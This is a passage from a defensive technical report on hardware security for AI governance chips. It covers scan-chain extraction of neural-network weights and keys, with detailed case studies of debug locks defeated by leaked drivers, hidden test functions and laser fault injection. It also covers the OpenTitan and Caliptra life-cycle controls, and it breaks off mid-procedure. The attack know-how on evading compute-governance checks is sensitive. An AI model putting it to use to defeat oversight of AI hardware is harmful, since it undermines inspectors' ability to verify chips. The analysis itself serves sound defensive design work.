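The same principle applies to other secrets that a chip combines with known data. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are often worth far more than the chip. *Stealing neural network models through the scan chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) showed how to recover weights from the intermediate results. *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Potluri and Ho, 2023) improved on that attack.

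Take one artificial neuron with two inputs. It multiplies them by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. If the function is reversible, an attacker who reads the neuron's output can recover the sum. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give the sum 0.5, which is the bias.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 2.5, so the first weight is 2.
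- Inputs 0 and 1 give −0.5, so the second weight is −1.

Finding three unknown numbers takes three readings. Potluri and Aysu's attack worked on one weight at a time, isolating a neuron and changing its input slightly. It needed 51,530 inputs for the smallest network in the comparison and about 3.3 million for the widest. It also failed on deeper networks, and in five of 14 cases the copy recognised handwritten digits no better than by guessing.

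Jiang and colleagues read every neuron in every layer at once and solved for all the weights together. A neuron with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns (784 weights and a bias), and the same 785 readings are enough for the whole network unless a later layer is wider. Their attack needed between 66 and about 1,600 times fewer inputs than the earlier attack, and the accuracy of each copied network was within one percentage point of the original's.

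The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those on a modern AI chip. Jiang and colleagues simulated everything in Python, on networks with at most five layers, and assumed the attacker knew the network's structure and could read the output of every layer. Their method also needs a reversible activation function, which excludes ReLU, a common choice that turns every negative number into zero. An AI accelerator passes most intermediate results through memories, which aren't part of the scan chains, and a large language model has billions of weights.

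The attacker in both studies works at an outside firm that assembles and tests chips. The weights on a governance chip normally belong to the chip's owner or the owner's customers, so the owner needs protection from the maker, its contractors and anyone else who can open test mode. This gives owners their own reason to want test access locked and to ask who else can unlock it.

### Clearing the cells

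One defence is to have the chip clear every cell when it leaves normal operation, so that data from a half-finished encryption never reaches the scan output.

A chip can't clear the cells at every switch between the two modes, because an ordinary scan test also switches after its one normal tick, and clearing them then would erase the test result. Da Rolt and some of his co-authors had earlier proposed a counter that tracks how many ticks of normal operation come before the switch. After one or two ticks, the chip treats the switch as part of a test and outputs the result. After more, it blocks the output while the old contents shift out.

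An attacker can still imitate a test by entering test mode, letting the chip clear itself, shifting a chosen input straight into the cipher's input cells, running one clock tick and reading the result. The AES circuit that Yang and colleagues attacked mixes the input with the key in a single tick, so the attack works if the key is still connected in test mode.

Clearing the cells needs few extra circuits, but it makes debugging harder because engineers who stop a chip after an error can no longer read what the cells held at that moment.

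### Keeping the real key out of test mode

*Secure Scan* proposed a stronger defence, which disconnects the key whenever scan is possible. The chip has extra cells called mirror key registers. It powers on in what Yang and colleagues called insecure mode, where scan works normally and the mirror registers hold whatever test key the engineer shifts in. The engineer can then run thousands of patterns through the cipher with made-up keys.

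To use the real key, the chip moves to secure mode, which connects the key and disables scan in the same step. The chip can leave secure mode only by being switched off, which also clears the intermediate results, so an attacker cannot use the scan chain to read values computed with the real key.

Yang and colleagues added the defence to four AES designs and measured the extra area:

| AES design | Gates before | Gates added | Increase |
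|---|---|---|---|
| One round circuit, calculates its round keys | 31,234 | 412 | 1.32% |
| One round circuit, stores its round keys | 30,854 | 412 | 1.34% |
| Ten round circuits, calculates round keys | 273,187 | 412 | 0.15% |
| Ten round circuits, stores round keys | 282,120 | 4,620 | 1.64% |

The last design adds more gates because it uses 11 round keys at the same time and needs a mirror register for each. On an AI chip with billions of transistors, even 4,620 gates would be negligible.

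The larger drawback is that engineers can no longer scan the circuit that stores and delivers the real key, though they can encrypt a known message and check the answer. They also can't read the cipher's internal state while it uses the real key, so a fault that appears only with certain keys would be hard to trace. Da Rolt and colleagues thought the scheme seemed to work properly, and the only limitation they noted was that the stored key itself goes untested.

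This protection depends on a few control signals, and an attacker who can turn scan back on in secure mode exposes the key again. Yang and colleagues suggested putting several switches in a row, so that a fault in one wouldn't be enough to turn scan on. They assumed that attackers can inject faults only at random. That assumption is risky for a governance chip, because its owner may have a laser and thousands of chips to practise on.

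The scheme also protects only secrets. It suits a location check well, but an owner could still get around a licence check by using insecure mode to set the cell that unlocks the computing units. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep a chip in insecure mode from doing useful work, for example by cutting it off from its main memory until the next restart.

### Scrambling the chain

A third group of defences leaves scan switched on but disguises the data in a way that supposedly only the factory's engineers know how to undo. *From Cryptography to Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2021) traces how researchers proposed such schemes and then broke them, often within a few years.

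An early version placed inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, at secret points between the cells. An attacker can find them by resetting the chip and reading out the chain. Suppose the chain is A, B, C, D, with an inverter between B and C. After a reset, all four cells hold 0. The bits from D and C come out as 0, but those from B and A pass through the inverter and come out as 1. The attacker sees 0, 0, 1, 1, and the change from 0 to 1 shows where the inverter is. An attacker who only compares two readings may not need to find the inverter, because it flips the same bits in both and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

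Later designers replaced the inverters with gates that combined each bit with earlier ones, so a reset chip would output only zeros. Other researchers located those gates too. The next version added a second feedback connection, and someone found a way around that as well.

Other schemes change the order of the cells. In 2004, Hely and colleagues proposed one that connects pieces of the chain in the right order only for someone with a test key. Yang and colleagues objected a year later that statistical analysis could still recover the order and the secret, and that the extra circuits took up a lot of space. Azar and colleagues pointed to *signature attacks*, which don't need the order. The attacker guesses part of the key, calculates how one bit of the result should change over many inputs, and looks for that sequence anywhere in the readings. In the four-bit example, inputs 3, 2, 7 and 0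 make the leftmost bit 1, 1, 0, 1. If some cell shows that sequence, the guess may be right, and the attacker can check it with more inputs.

Many of these schemes also relied on the attacker not knowing how the chain was built. Azar and colleagues considered this assumption outdated, because specialists can now remove a chip's layers one by one, photograph them and reconstruct the circuit. An owner with ten thousand governance chips could easily sacrifice a few to do this.

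Designers of more recent schemes therefore assume that the attacker has the full circuit diagram and lacks only a key. *ScanSAT* (2019) distinguished static schemes, which use one key for the chip's whole life, from dynamic ones, which keep updating it, and aimed to unlock both. It builds on an earlier attack for recovering other keys hidden in chips. A program looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different results, tries it on a working chip, and discards the keys that give the wrong result. It repeats this until only correct keys are left. The four-bit table above is a small version done by hand. According to Azar and colleagues, the original attack often took only a few minutes when the scan chain was open. *ScanSAT* extended it to scrambled chains by rewriting the many ticks of shifting as one equivalent calculation.

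Changing the key frequently doesn't necessarily help. In one dynamic scheme, a small circuit calculates each new key from the previous one, so an attacker who finds the starting value can calculate the rest.

Scrambling has worked less well than keeping the real key out of test mode, mainly because data that depends on the secret still leaves the chip. It also needs a test key, which the maker has to give to every factory that tests the chip. Its main advantage is that authorized engineers keep full access, even while the chip is using its secrets.

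Designers of other protections now tend to assume that somebody has secured the scan chain. In *ARIANNA*, Collini, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) presented a tool that hides parts of a design in reconfigurable circuits so that a factory can't copy them. They reviewed several attacks on such circuits and found that all needed at least some scan access, so they assumed that the designer would blow fuses after testing or use a secure-scan scheme.

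### What the attacker still needs

Every scan attack requires test mode. Da Rolt and colleagues wrote that the attacks aren't feasible if a chip can't switch between normal operation and test mode. Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers* reported an early debate about this in 2004. One panellist took a similar view, arguing that proper control of a chip's life cycle would keep test features closed whenever secrets were in use. Karri, one of the three researchers behind the DES attack, was far more pessimistic. Both positions are still reasonable, because a well-built lock on test mode does stop the attack, yet people have repeatedly reached test and debug functions on chips already sold.

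A governance chip's owner may also be able to bypass the lock. Da Rolt and colleagues divided attackers into four classes. The weakest has only the published documentation and control of the test pins, while an insider knows how the chains are arranged. The strongest can open the package and place probes on the wires inside. Blowing fuses at the ends of a chain stops the other three classes, but the strongest can still connect to the chain behind the blown fuses.

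Designers can make probing harder by adding cells that should hold 0 in normal operation. If someone shifts data through the chain, other values will probably reach those cells, and the chip can raise an alarm. Da Rolt and colleagues stressed that such alarms work only when combined with a lock on test mode.

The other limit on the attack is the number of cells. Yang and colleagues considered chains of several hundred, whereas a large AI accelerator may have many millions, most of them unrelated to the key. They expected the extra cells to make the attack harder, though not impossible.

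Reading so many cells mainly requires time. Suppose an accelerator has a hundred million cells in a thousand parallel chains and shifts ten million times a second. One reading takes a hundredth of a second, and a thousand readings take ten seconds. Through a single JTAG wire, the same thousand readings would take about three hours.

Finding the right cells needn't be much harder. If the attacker uses 50 inputs, a cell that is independently and equally likely to hold 0 or 1 at each reading has a one in 2<sup>50</sup> chance of matching a predicted sequence. Even with a hundred million such cells and all 256 possible values of a key byte, the chance of any false match is less than one in ten thousand. Real cells aren't this random, and a chip with many blocks running independently may never be in exactly the same state twice. The attacker would need more readings to average out the differences,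 and might have to stop the other blocks first.

On many large chips, the test circuits can help an attacker isolate the block that handles the keys. IEEE 1500, a chip-testing standard, lets engineers connect to one block at a time. Da Rolt and colleagues warned that an attacker can use it to connect to the key-handling block alone, which makes the readings much easier to analyse. Giving the root of trust its own scan chain lets the maker lock it separately from the computing units, but an attacker who gets past that lock has only a few thousand cells to search instead of a hundred million.

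## How have debug ports and factory modes been opened on chips already sold?

A scan attack, like any other use of test or debug access, has to get past the maker's locks, and people have done so on chips already on sale. In the five cases below, either the maker released code meant for its own developers, the chip contained a function missing from its public documentation, or an attacker physically disturbed the circuit that enforced the lock.

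The cases also differ in whether the maker could repair the chips it had sold. Repairing a governance chip would also depend on its owner, because an owner who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install the fix.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent for restricting what an owner may do with a GPU came from cryptocurrency mining, not AI or export law. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards, because chips that draw graphics are also good at the repetitive calculations that earn coins. Nvidia wanted the cards to reach gamers. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for its new GeForce RTX 3060 would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of cards that had no display outputs.

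The chip itself could mine at full speed. Its owner had physical possession of it and a financial reason to remove the limit, because an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day.

Nvidia's engineers had driver code that removed the limiter. The company later said this code was for internal development. The engineers would have had good reasons to run a card without the limiter, such as checking whether the limiter or a fault had caused a slowdown.

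Nvidia relied on digital signatures to stop owners from using altered drivers. A spokesman described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond Drivers*. Every driver released for the card had included the limiter, so owners could not avoid it by installing an older one.

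In March, less than a month after the launch, Nvidia published a preview driver for developers and people who test early versions of Windows. Two hardware news sites found that the card could mine at full speed with this driver. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

The cards accepted the driver without anyone breaking the handshake, because Nvidia had signed it, as Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The driver also had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could use it indefinitely.

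The mistake exposed no keys, and some restrictions remained. The driver still checked for signs of a mining machine, such as a narrow connection between the card and the computer. It also ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia couldn't fix the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using the old driver. It changed the cards it shipped from mid-May 2021 so that they required a newer driver. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would accept only newer start-up firmware, which would reject older drivers.

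Outsiders later got around the limiter without Nvidia's help. In May 2022 the mining-software company NiceHash claimed to have fully unlocked some cards with a later version of the limiter, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). NiceHash soon claimed that every RTX 30 series card was either fully or 90 per cent unlocked, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

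Nvidia's limiter had to detect mining from the characteristics of the calculation, so miners could try to disguise it. A licence check that blocks all computation doesn't have this weakness, but signed development code would defeat it just as easily.

The maker of a governance chip couldn't force updates here by issuing new licences only to chips with current firmware, because a chip whose firmware skips the licence check doesn't need a new licence. It would be safer to sign development code with a separate key that chips in the production state reject. The maker could also tie each signature to individual chips, so that a leaked copy wouldn't run on any others.

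### Intel's debug logic

In November 2021, Intel (2021) disclosed that some of its Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors allowed someone with physical access to activate "test or debug logic" while the chip was running. Intel rated the severity of the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2021-0146, at 7.1 out of 10 because the attack was difficult but required no password or account and could give the attacker extensive control.

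Intel's advisory doesn't explain how the chip should have kept this logic closed or how an attacker opens it. Mark Ermolov and Dmitry Sklyarov of the security company Positive Technologies found the flaw with Maxim Goryachy, an independent researcher. Positive Technologies described it as a debugging function with excessive privileges and too little protection, according to ITPro's *Intel CPU flaw could enable hackers to attack PCs*. Ermolov said in CISO MAG's *Intel processor vulnerability* that such errors happen because manufacturers often don't think of their built-in debugging tools as a way in for attackers.

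MITRE's *CWE-1191*, an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses, distinguishes two errors. A chip may fail to check who is using the debug port, or it may give a debug user more access than their permission level should allow. "Excessive privileges" sounds more like the second. A governance chip could have this flaw if its maker let a repair shop debug the computing units and the same permission also gave access to the root of trust.

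Even a debug port that requires a secret can be opened if the check contains a small mistake. MITRE gives an example from a 2021 chip-hacking competition, where a debug port was supposed to check a 512-bit secret but used only 32 bits of it and filled the rest with zeros. That leaves about four billion possibilities, which an attacker making a hundred thousand guesses a second could try in 12 hours.

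The Intel flaw exposed keys. Its finders said a thief could extract the encryption key from a stolen laptop and read its files. They also said an intruder could extract an e-reader's root key for EPID, Intel's scheme for letting a chip prove to a remote computer that it is genuine. The intruder could then download books as if from a genuine device and distribute copies. An owner who stole the equivalent key from a governance chip could forge attestations.

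Ermolov later found a new way to exploit this flaw and four older ones, all of which Intel had already fixed. Positive Technologies said that the flaws had previously allowed only partial compromise, but that the new method could lead to a complete breach of affected machines. Early estimates of the harm a debug flaw can do may therefore be too low.

Intel could repair processors already sold, but it depended on other companies to deliver the repair. *CVE-2021-0146*, a page kept by the developers of the Linux operating system Debian, explains that the fix must be in place before the processor has fully started. An operating system loads too late to supply it, so each maker of computers or circuit boards has to issue its own update. That can be slow for products other than computers. Help Net Security's *Intel chip flaw could enable attacks on laptops, cars, medical devices (CVE-2021-0146)*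 reported that, according to the people who found the flaw, car makers used one of the affected Atom series in more than 30 models.

An update also can't undo the theft of a key. If the owner of a governance chip had extracted its device secret before installing the update, inspectors would have to stop trusting that chip's identity, but they might never learn of the extraction.

### The undocumented factory mode in the ProASIC3

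The ProASIC3, sold by the American company Microsemi, is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that customers configure with their own circuit after buying it. The configuration is often a valuable secret, and the chip had no documented command for reading it back.

In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported finding undocumented commands that worked through the chip's JTAG port. A secret key protected these commands, and the researchers recovered it by measuring small variations in the chip's electrical behaviour.

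ASSET InterTech warned that attackers can try the unlisted JTAG codes. This is fairly easy. An unused code normally connects the port's input to its output through a single cell, so a code that does anything else probably leads to a hidden function. If the codes are eight bits long, there are only 256 to try. MITRE advises makers not to rely on this kind of secrecy alone.

Skorobogatov and Woods wrote that the hidden access let an attacker read the chip's configuration, change its keys and security settings, or permanently damage it. They called the access a backdoor and argued that Microsemi couldn't remove it from chips already sold because it was part of the silicon.

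Microsemi rejected that description and said it had been unable to confirm the findings. According to the company, the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled on chips it shipped. Microsemi said that once a customer had configured a chip, the facility opened only with that customer's passcode, and that customers could choose a stricter setting that disabled passcodes. If Microsemi was right, customers could protect chips they already owned, provided they knew about the setting and could still change it.

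The two sides may have been describing the same circuits. The researchers presented no evidence for the suggestion in some early press coverage that China had planted the access, and a leftover factory mode is a more ordinary explanation. They also didn't show that anyone had added the access to betray the customer, so "backdoor" fits better in its broader sense of any undocumented way around the customer's protections.

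An owner who finds a factory mode on a governance chip can use it whether or not the maker meant to leave it accessible, though the maker's intent matters for assigning blame.

### The unexplained registers in Apple's iPhones

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered spyware on its own staff's iPhones, part of a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers, whom nobody has publicly identified with certainty, sent an invisible message that infected a phone without any action by its user, and then exploited several flaws in turn. That December, Kaspersky researchers Boris Larin, Leonid Bezvershenko and Georgy Kucherin described the most puzzling of the flaws, CVE-2023-38606.

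The processors in recent iPhones protect the most sensitive parts of memory even from an attacker who has taken over much of the operating system. The attackers got around this protection with a set of hardware registers, small storage locations through which software controls a circuit. They wrote data, a destination address and a checksum to these registers, and the chip put the data at that address without applying the protection.

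Apple hadn't documented the registers, and the Kaspersky researchers found no firmware that used them. They guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had needed the registers for debugging or testing, or that Apple had left them in the chip by mistake. With no firmware to study, they couldn't explain how the attackers had learned to use the registers. In its public notice about the flaw, Apple said only that an app might be able to alter sensitive parts of the system.

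As far as outsiders can tell, only secrecy protected the registers. The checksum had to be correct, but anyone who knew the method could calculate it.

Apple fixed phones already in use with a July 2023 update that stopped software from reaching the registers' addresses, though the registers are still in the silicon. The fix worked because iPhone owners wanted protection from spies and installed the update. If a governance chip had such registers, its owner could keep using them by staying on the old firmware, unless the chip blocked outdated versions.

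This attack also needed no physical access, because software could reach the registers. Locking the JTAG port would have made no difference.

### Fault injection and the RP2350

A digital circuit works only if its signals settle before the next tick of the clock. An attacker can inject a fault by briefly lowering the supply voltage. This slows the gates, so a cell may store a wrong value or a processor may skip an instruction. A magnetic pulse from a coil above the chip has a similar effect on a smaller area. A laser is the most precise of the three methods. Its light frees electric charges in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a single cell.

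Researchers have tried all three methods on the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024 and sells for about a dollar. Developers use its debug port to halt the processors and inspect memory. A company that builds the chip into a product can then close the port by permanently changing one of the chip's settings.

Raspberry Pi designed the chip to resist faults. The chip stores eight copies of the debug setting and keeps debug disabled if at least three of them are set to disabled, so an attacker would have to change six copies to open it. It also has detectors that halt it when the voltage changes suddenly, and a small extra processor that double-checks critical steps during start-up.

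Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip within a month, as the company's *Security through transparency* describes. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and doubled the prize. It received four valid entries and paid each the full $20,000. A security firm it had hired found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) presented all five in *Security through Transparency* at WOOT, a conference on attack techniques.

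Aedan Cullen's attack reopened debug access on the RP2350 regardless of the stored setting. When the chip starts, a circuit reads its security settings from permanent memory. To detect interference with the power supply, the circuit also reads a known fixed value and stops if the result doesn't match. But if the memory loses power, it may keep returning the last value read from it.

Cullen cut the memory's power immediately after one of these checks, so the memory kept returning the known value instead of the real settings. Later checks passed because they expected that value. The value happened to have a 0 where a 1 would have disabled debug access, so the chip started with its debug port open and Cullen could read the secret.

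Keeping eight copies didn't help because the circuit read the same wrong value for all of them. Redundancy protects against faults that affect each copy separately, but a single fault in the path they share can make them all read wrong.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimated that someone could repeat this attack with equipment costing well under $1,000. Expertise is usually a bigger obstacle than equipment. Marius Muench, who used a voltage drop to make the chip run unsigned code, said his own entry took several months and involved many dead ends.

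The other attacks showed why detectors offer only partial protection. Muench and colleagues explained that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the code Muench's team attacked ran on a slower clock. The detectors also measure only at particular places on the chip, so they may miss a magnetic pulse aimed somewhere else. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs.

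### What Raspberry Pi could repair

Customers could block two of the five attacks by permanently turning off the functions those attacks used, including updates over USB in one case. A third attack read the permanent memory with an ion beam, which customers could make harder by storing their secrets differently. For chips already sold, Raspberry Pi had no remedy for Cullen's attack or for one that used a laser during start-up.

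Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, in July 2025. Engineers corrected the start-up code and the circuits around the permanent memory by changing some of the wiring layers that connect the gates, without redesigning the whole chip. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 fixed every flaw from the challenge except the one that involved the ion beam. The company stopped making the earlier version and withdrew the remaining stock from distributors. By then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, which the new chip does not fix.

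The maker of a governance chip would probably benefit from running a public challenge like this before selling the chip at scale, because it would learn of flaws while it could still change the design. Raspberry Pi ran its challenge after launch, but before the chip was common in products that depend on its security.

### How a laser reopened debug on the revised chip

In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) showed another way the A4's debug lock could fail. The attack targeted a register that can override the stored setting, rather than the setting itself.

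The register lets trusted firmware reopen debug access while the chip is running. For each of the chip's two processors, it has one bit for ordinary debug access and one for access to protected memory. Setting both bits for one processor is enough to read everything the trusted firmware can read.

Plin first had to find these bits on the chip. Transistors glow faintly in infrared when they switch, and a sensitive camera can photograph the glow through the back of the silicon. He took long exposures while a program repeatedly switched selected bits of the register on and off, then did the same with other bits. Subtracting one set of images from the other removed most of the light from the rest of the chip. Each comparison took about 11 hours of exposures, and Plin made five.

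He used the images to decide where to aim the laser. He searched an area equal to about 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic and found two spots, less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart, where a pulse would set the bits he needed.

He then locked the chip as a customer would, with debug permanently disabled and the voltage detectors at their most sensitive setting. He reopened debug access in as little as five seconds, using only the debug port's responses to tell whether each laser pulse had worked. Access stayed open until the processor restarted. The pulses also set the register's lock bits, which exist to prevent accidental changes, so the chip's firmware could no longer close the access.

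This didn't expose the secret at first, because the firmware blocks access to it each time the chip starts. However, the RP2350 has a rescue function that restarts the chip and stops it before that firmware runs, and this function works even when debug is disabled. Plin used it, reopened debug access with the laser, and read the secret. He noted that firmware can't fully prevent the attack because it doesn't run during the attack.

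An attacker would have to change six stored copies to turn off the permanent setting, but only two bits to override it, so the extra copies don't protect against an attack on the override. Plin concluded that redundancy should extend all the way from the permanent memory to the register that grants access.

This is hard to avoid on a chip with a debug unlock, because nobody can restore a blown fuse and the unlock therefore needs a circuit that overrides it. Designers could make that circuit require a long pattern held in cells spread across the chip, so that flipping one or two cells would produce an invalid pattern and trigger a halt. They could leave out the override for the root of trust.

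A licence check would have the same weakness if the chip verified the signature carefully but stored the result in a single cell, which a laser could flip.

Plin's experiment was limited to one chip, which he used both to find the right spots and to carry out the attack. A real attacker would have to practise on one copy and hope that the positions were the same on another. Reaching the back of the silicon also requires destructive preparation, and the equipment cost about $250,000.

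### Which failures could happen on a data-centre accelerator?

| Case | Type of failure | What the attacker needs for each chip | Repair of sold chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | released development code | a copy of the driver | none |
| Intel processors | hidden function | physical access | firmware from the board's maker |
| Microsemi ProASIC3 | hidden function | the key and the JTAG port | disputed |
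| Apple iPhones | hidden function | software access | software update |
| RP2350, first version | lock defeated physically | control of one power supply | none for the debug attack |
| RP2350 A4 | lock defeated physically | an opened chip and a laser | no complete fix in firmware |

Two cases don't fit the classification perfectly. Intel's flaw counts as a hidden function only if we accept its finders' description, and Skorobogatov and Woods needed physical measurements to obtain the key to the hidden function they found.

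Released development code is the most direct threat to a data-centre accelerator. These chips depend on drivers and firmware that their makers update for years, and a maker could repeat Nvidia's mistake in any release. One signed file could unlock every chip of the same model at almost no cost, and it would be easy to copy and share. An engineering sample leaked from a customer's laboratory would be less useful because it is only one chip, though its owner could use it to look for other weaknesses.

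Accelerators could also contain hidden functions, because they combine many blocks, some from outside suppliers, and the seller may not know every test mode in them. MITRE recommends checking, both before and after manufacture, that debug ports aren't open by default. It also recommends sending the ports large numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether any give unauthorized access, but rates that method only moderately effective.

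A chip's maker may not find out when an owner discovers a hidden function. In four of the five cases, researchers or journalists published the problem. The attackers behind Operation Triangulation kept the one they used secret, and it was discovered because they had targeted a security company. The owner of a governance chip would have the same reason to keep a discovery secret.

Physical attacks are harder to carry over from a one-dollar microcontroller to a large accelerator. The accelerator has several hundred times as much silicon to search, and its cells are so small that a laser spot would cover several at once. But makers normally mount such chips face down, so the back of the silicon is accessible once someone removes the cooler and any lid. The price of the equipment wouldn't stop a large owner, since $250,000 spread over ten thousand chips is $25 each, though skilled labour would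 probably cost more.

A laser is a poor way to disable a licence check across a data centre, because the owner would have to repeat the attack on every chip each time it restarted. It is better suited to stealing a device secret, which the owner needs to read only once. Opening one chip is enough if all the chips share a secret, but if each has its own, the owner has to open every chip and keep it working afterwards.

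An owner could also use one opened chip to read the governance feature's firmware and look for errors. If they found one that software could exploit, they could attack the rest of their chips without opening them.

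## How do current chips give debug access only to authorized people?

To reopen debug access safely, a chip needs a record of its life-cycle state that nobody can set back to an earlier stage, and a way to check that whoever requests access is authorized. Two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, document both in enough detail to follow each step. Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle circuit but adds a type of debug unlock that OpenTitan's designers rejected as too dangerous.

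### OpenTitan's life-cycle states

OpenTitan records the life-cycle state in fuses. When the chip powers on, a circuit called the life-cycle controller reads them and opens or closes each kind of access. The controller has already gone to manufacture in a chip called Earl Grey, according to OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification*. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* distinguishes nine states:

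| State | OpenTitan's name | Scan and other test functions | Memory back doors | Processor debug | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | RAW | no | no | no | no |
| Test locked | TEST_LOCKED | no | no | no | no |
| Test unlocked | TEST_UNLOCKED | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Development | DEV | no | no | yes | yes |
| Production | PROD | no | no | no | yes |
| Final production | PROD_END | no | no | no | yes |
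| Returned | RMA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scrapped | SCRAP | no | no | no | no |
| Invalid | INVALID | no | no | no | no |

There are eight test-unlocked states with locked ones between them, so the maker can lock chips before shipping them to another factory and unlock them on arrival. Engineers find faults in a chip's flash memory through memory back doors, which are paths that bypass the memory's normal protection. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the last test-unlocked state closes these back doors so that the factory can write confidential data to flash without leaving it readable. A chip enters the invalid state if damage or an attack leaves its fuses matching none of the other states.

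Some moves between states require a token, which is a 128-bit password:

| Move | What the chip requires |
|---|---|
| Raw to test unlocked | a token that is the same for every chip of the design |
| Test unlocked to test locked | nothing |
| Test locked to test unlocked | a token, shared or unique as the maker chooses |
| Test to development, production or final production | a second token, shared or unique as the maker chooses |
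| Test unlocked to returned | nothing |
| Development or production to returned | a token unique to the chip |
| Any state except invalid to scrapped | nothing |

All these moves are irreversible, because a fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. OpenTitan writes the state in 20 groups of fuses. Each group can take the values A, B, K and L, but only in that order, since each value keeps all the 1s of the previous one and adds a few more. Three of the groups are enough to show how this rules out certain moves:

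| State | Group 4 | Group 8 | Group 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | B | K | A |
| Production | A | B | B |
| Final production | A | B | L |
| Returned | L | L | K |

Moving a chip from the production state to the returned state advances all three groups. Moving it from final production to returned would require changing group 12 from L back to K, which the fuses can't do. A maker that sells chips in the final production state therefore can't reopen debug access on them, even if a court orders it to. The fuses also prevent a production chip from becoming a development chip, which has debug open, because group 12 would have to change from B back to A.

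Each group has its own set of values, so if the memory repeated one value everywhere, as the RP2350's did in Cullen's attack, the chip would most likely enter the invalid state, with all access closed.

The controller stores a hash of each token instead of the token itself, and hashes any token it receives before comparing the two, so someone who reads the fuses still can't unlock the chip. It allows only 24 moves over the chip's life, counting failed attempts. It adds to the count before it checks the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt.

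The owner of a governance chip could probably exploit this limit by entering wrong tokens until the count reached 24. After that, no one could ever move the chip to the returned state, where the maker's engineers might find signs of tampering.

### Why root secrets have to wait until test access closes

OpenTitan's hardware prevents the root secrets, its equivalent of the device secret, from being written in any test state. Its control signals can keep programs from reading or changing the fuses that hold these secrets, but the signals don't affect scan, so a test machine could still shift the secrets out.

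The factory runs its scan tests while the chip has no root secrets, then permanently moves the chip out of the test states, which closes scan. It writes the secrets and locks the fuses that hold them only after scan is closed. Once the fuses are locked, software can no longer read the secrets, and only the circuit that derives keys can use them.

On a governance chip, this would prevent anyone from mistakenly provisioning keys before the last scan test. It also restricts the production schedule, because the packaging firm has to finish its scan tests before anyone can give the chip an identity. The tokens for leaving the test states are an exception. The factory writes them in the first unlocked test state, because the chip can't leave the test states without them.

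### Why OpenTitan has no debug unlock in production

To debug a production chip that a customer has sent back, the maker has to enter that chip's token and move the chip to the returned state. The chip can then never go back into service, even if the fault turns out to be in a cable. For an AI accelerator, that can mean losing hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Before an OpenTitan chip moves to the returned state, the hardware erases everything the owner stored in flash. The controller also mixes the chip's current state into the calculation of its keys, so a returned chip has different keys than it had in production. OpenTitan's designers did this to protect the owner from the maker, which could otherwise move the owner's chip to the returned state and impersonate the owner.

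On a governance chip, the same mechanism would work against an owner who obtained the token. They could unlock debug access, but the chip's attestations would no longer match the identity on the inspector's list. This holds only if at least one input to the calculation stays secret, because someone who had read every input through the open scan chains could redo the calculation with the production value.

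OpenTitan's designers considered a temporary debug unlock for production chips but rejected it. They thought the unlock would have to expire after a set time and number of restarts, which requires a tamper-proof timer and a permanent restart counter. Each unlock would also need a fresh random challenge so that nobody could reuse an old permission. They also judged the unlock too dangerous for production because an outsider with debug access can take control of the processor without its software detecting it.

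### Unlocking a Caliptra chip step by step

Caliptra is a root of trust for data-centre processors, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open-source chip design, develops it with the Open Compute Project. Version 2.1 of its subsystem, from October 2025, combines the Caliptra core with a life-cycle controller, fuses and a second processor for the chip maker's own firmware. The subsystem replaces OpenTitan's development state with a manufacturing state, in which the factory writes the device secret.

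CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) also describes a procedure for unlocking debug access in production without changing the life-cycle state. Suppose a customer returns a GPU with a faulty memory controller, and the maker has assigned unlock level 3 to that part of the chip.

1. **Signal the intent.** The engineer sets a pin on the chip high and restarts it. Software can't do this, so a hacker who has taken over the server from a distance can't start an unlock. The pin is no obstacle to an owner, who can reach the board.
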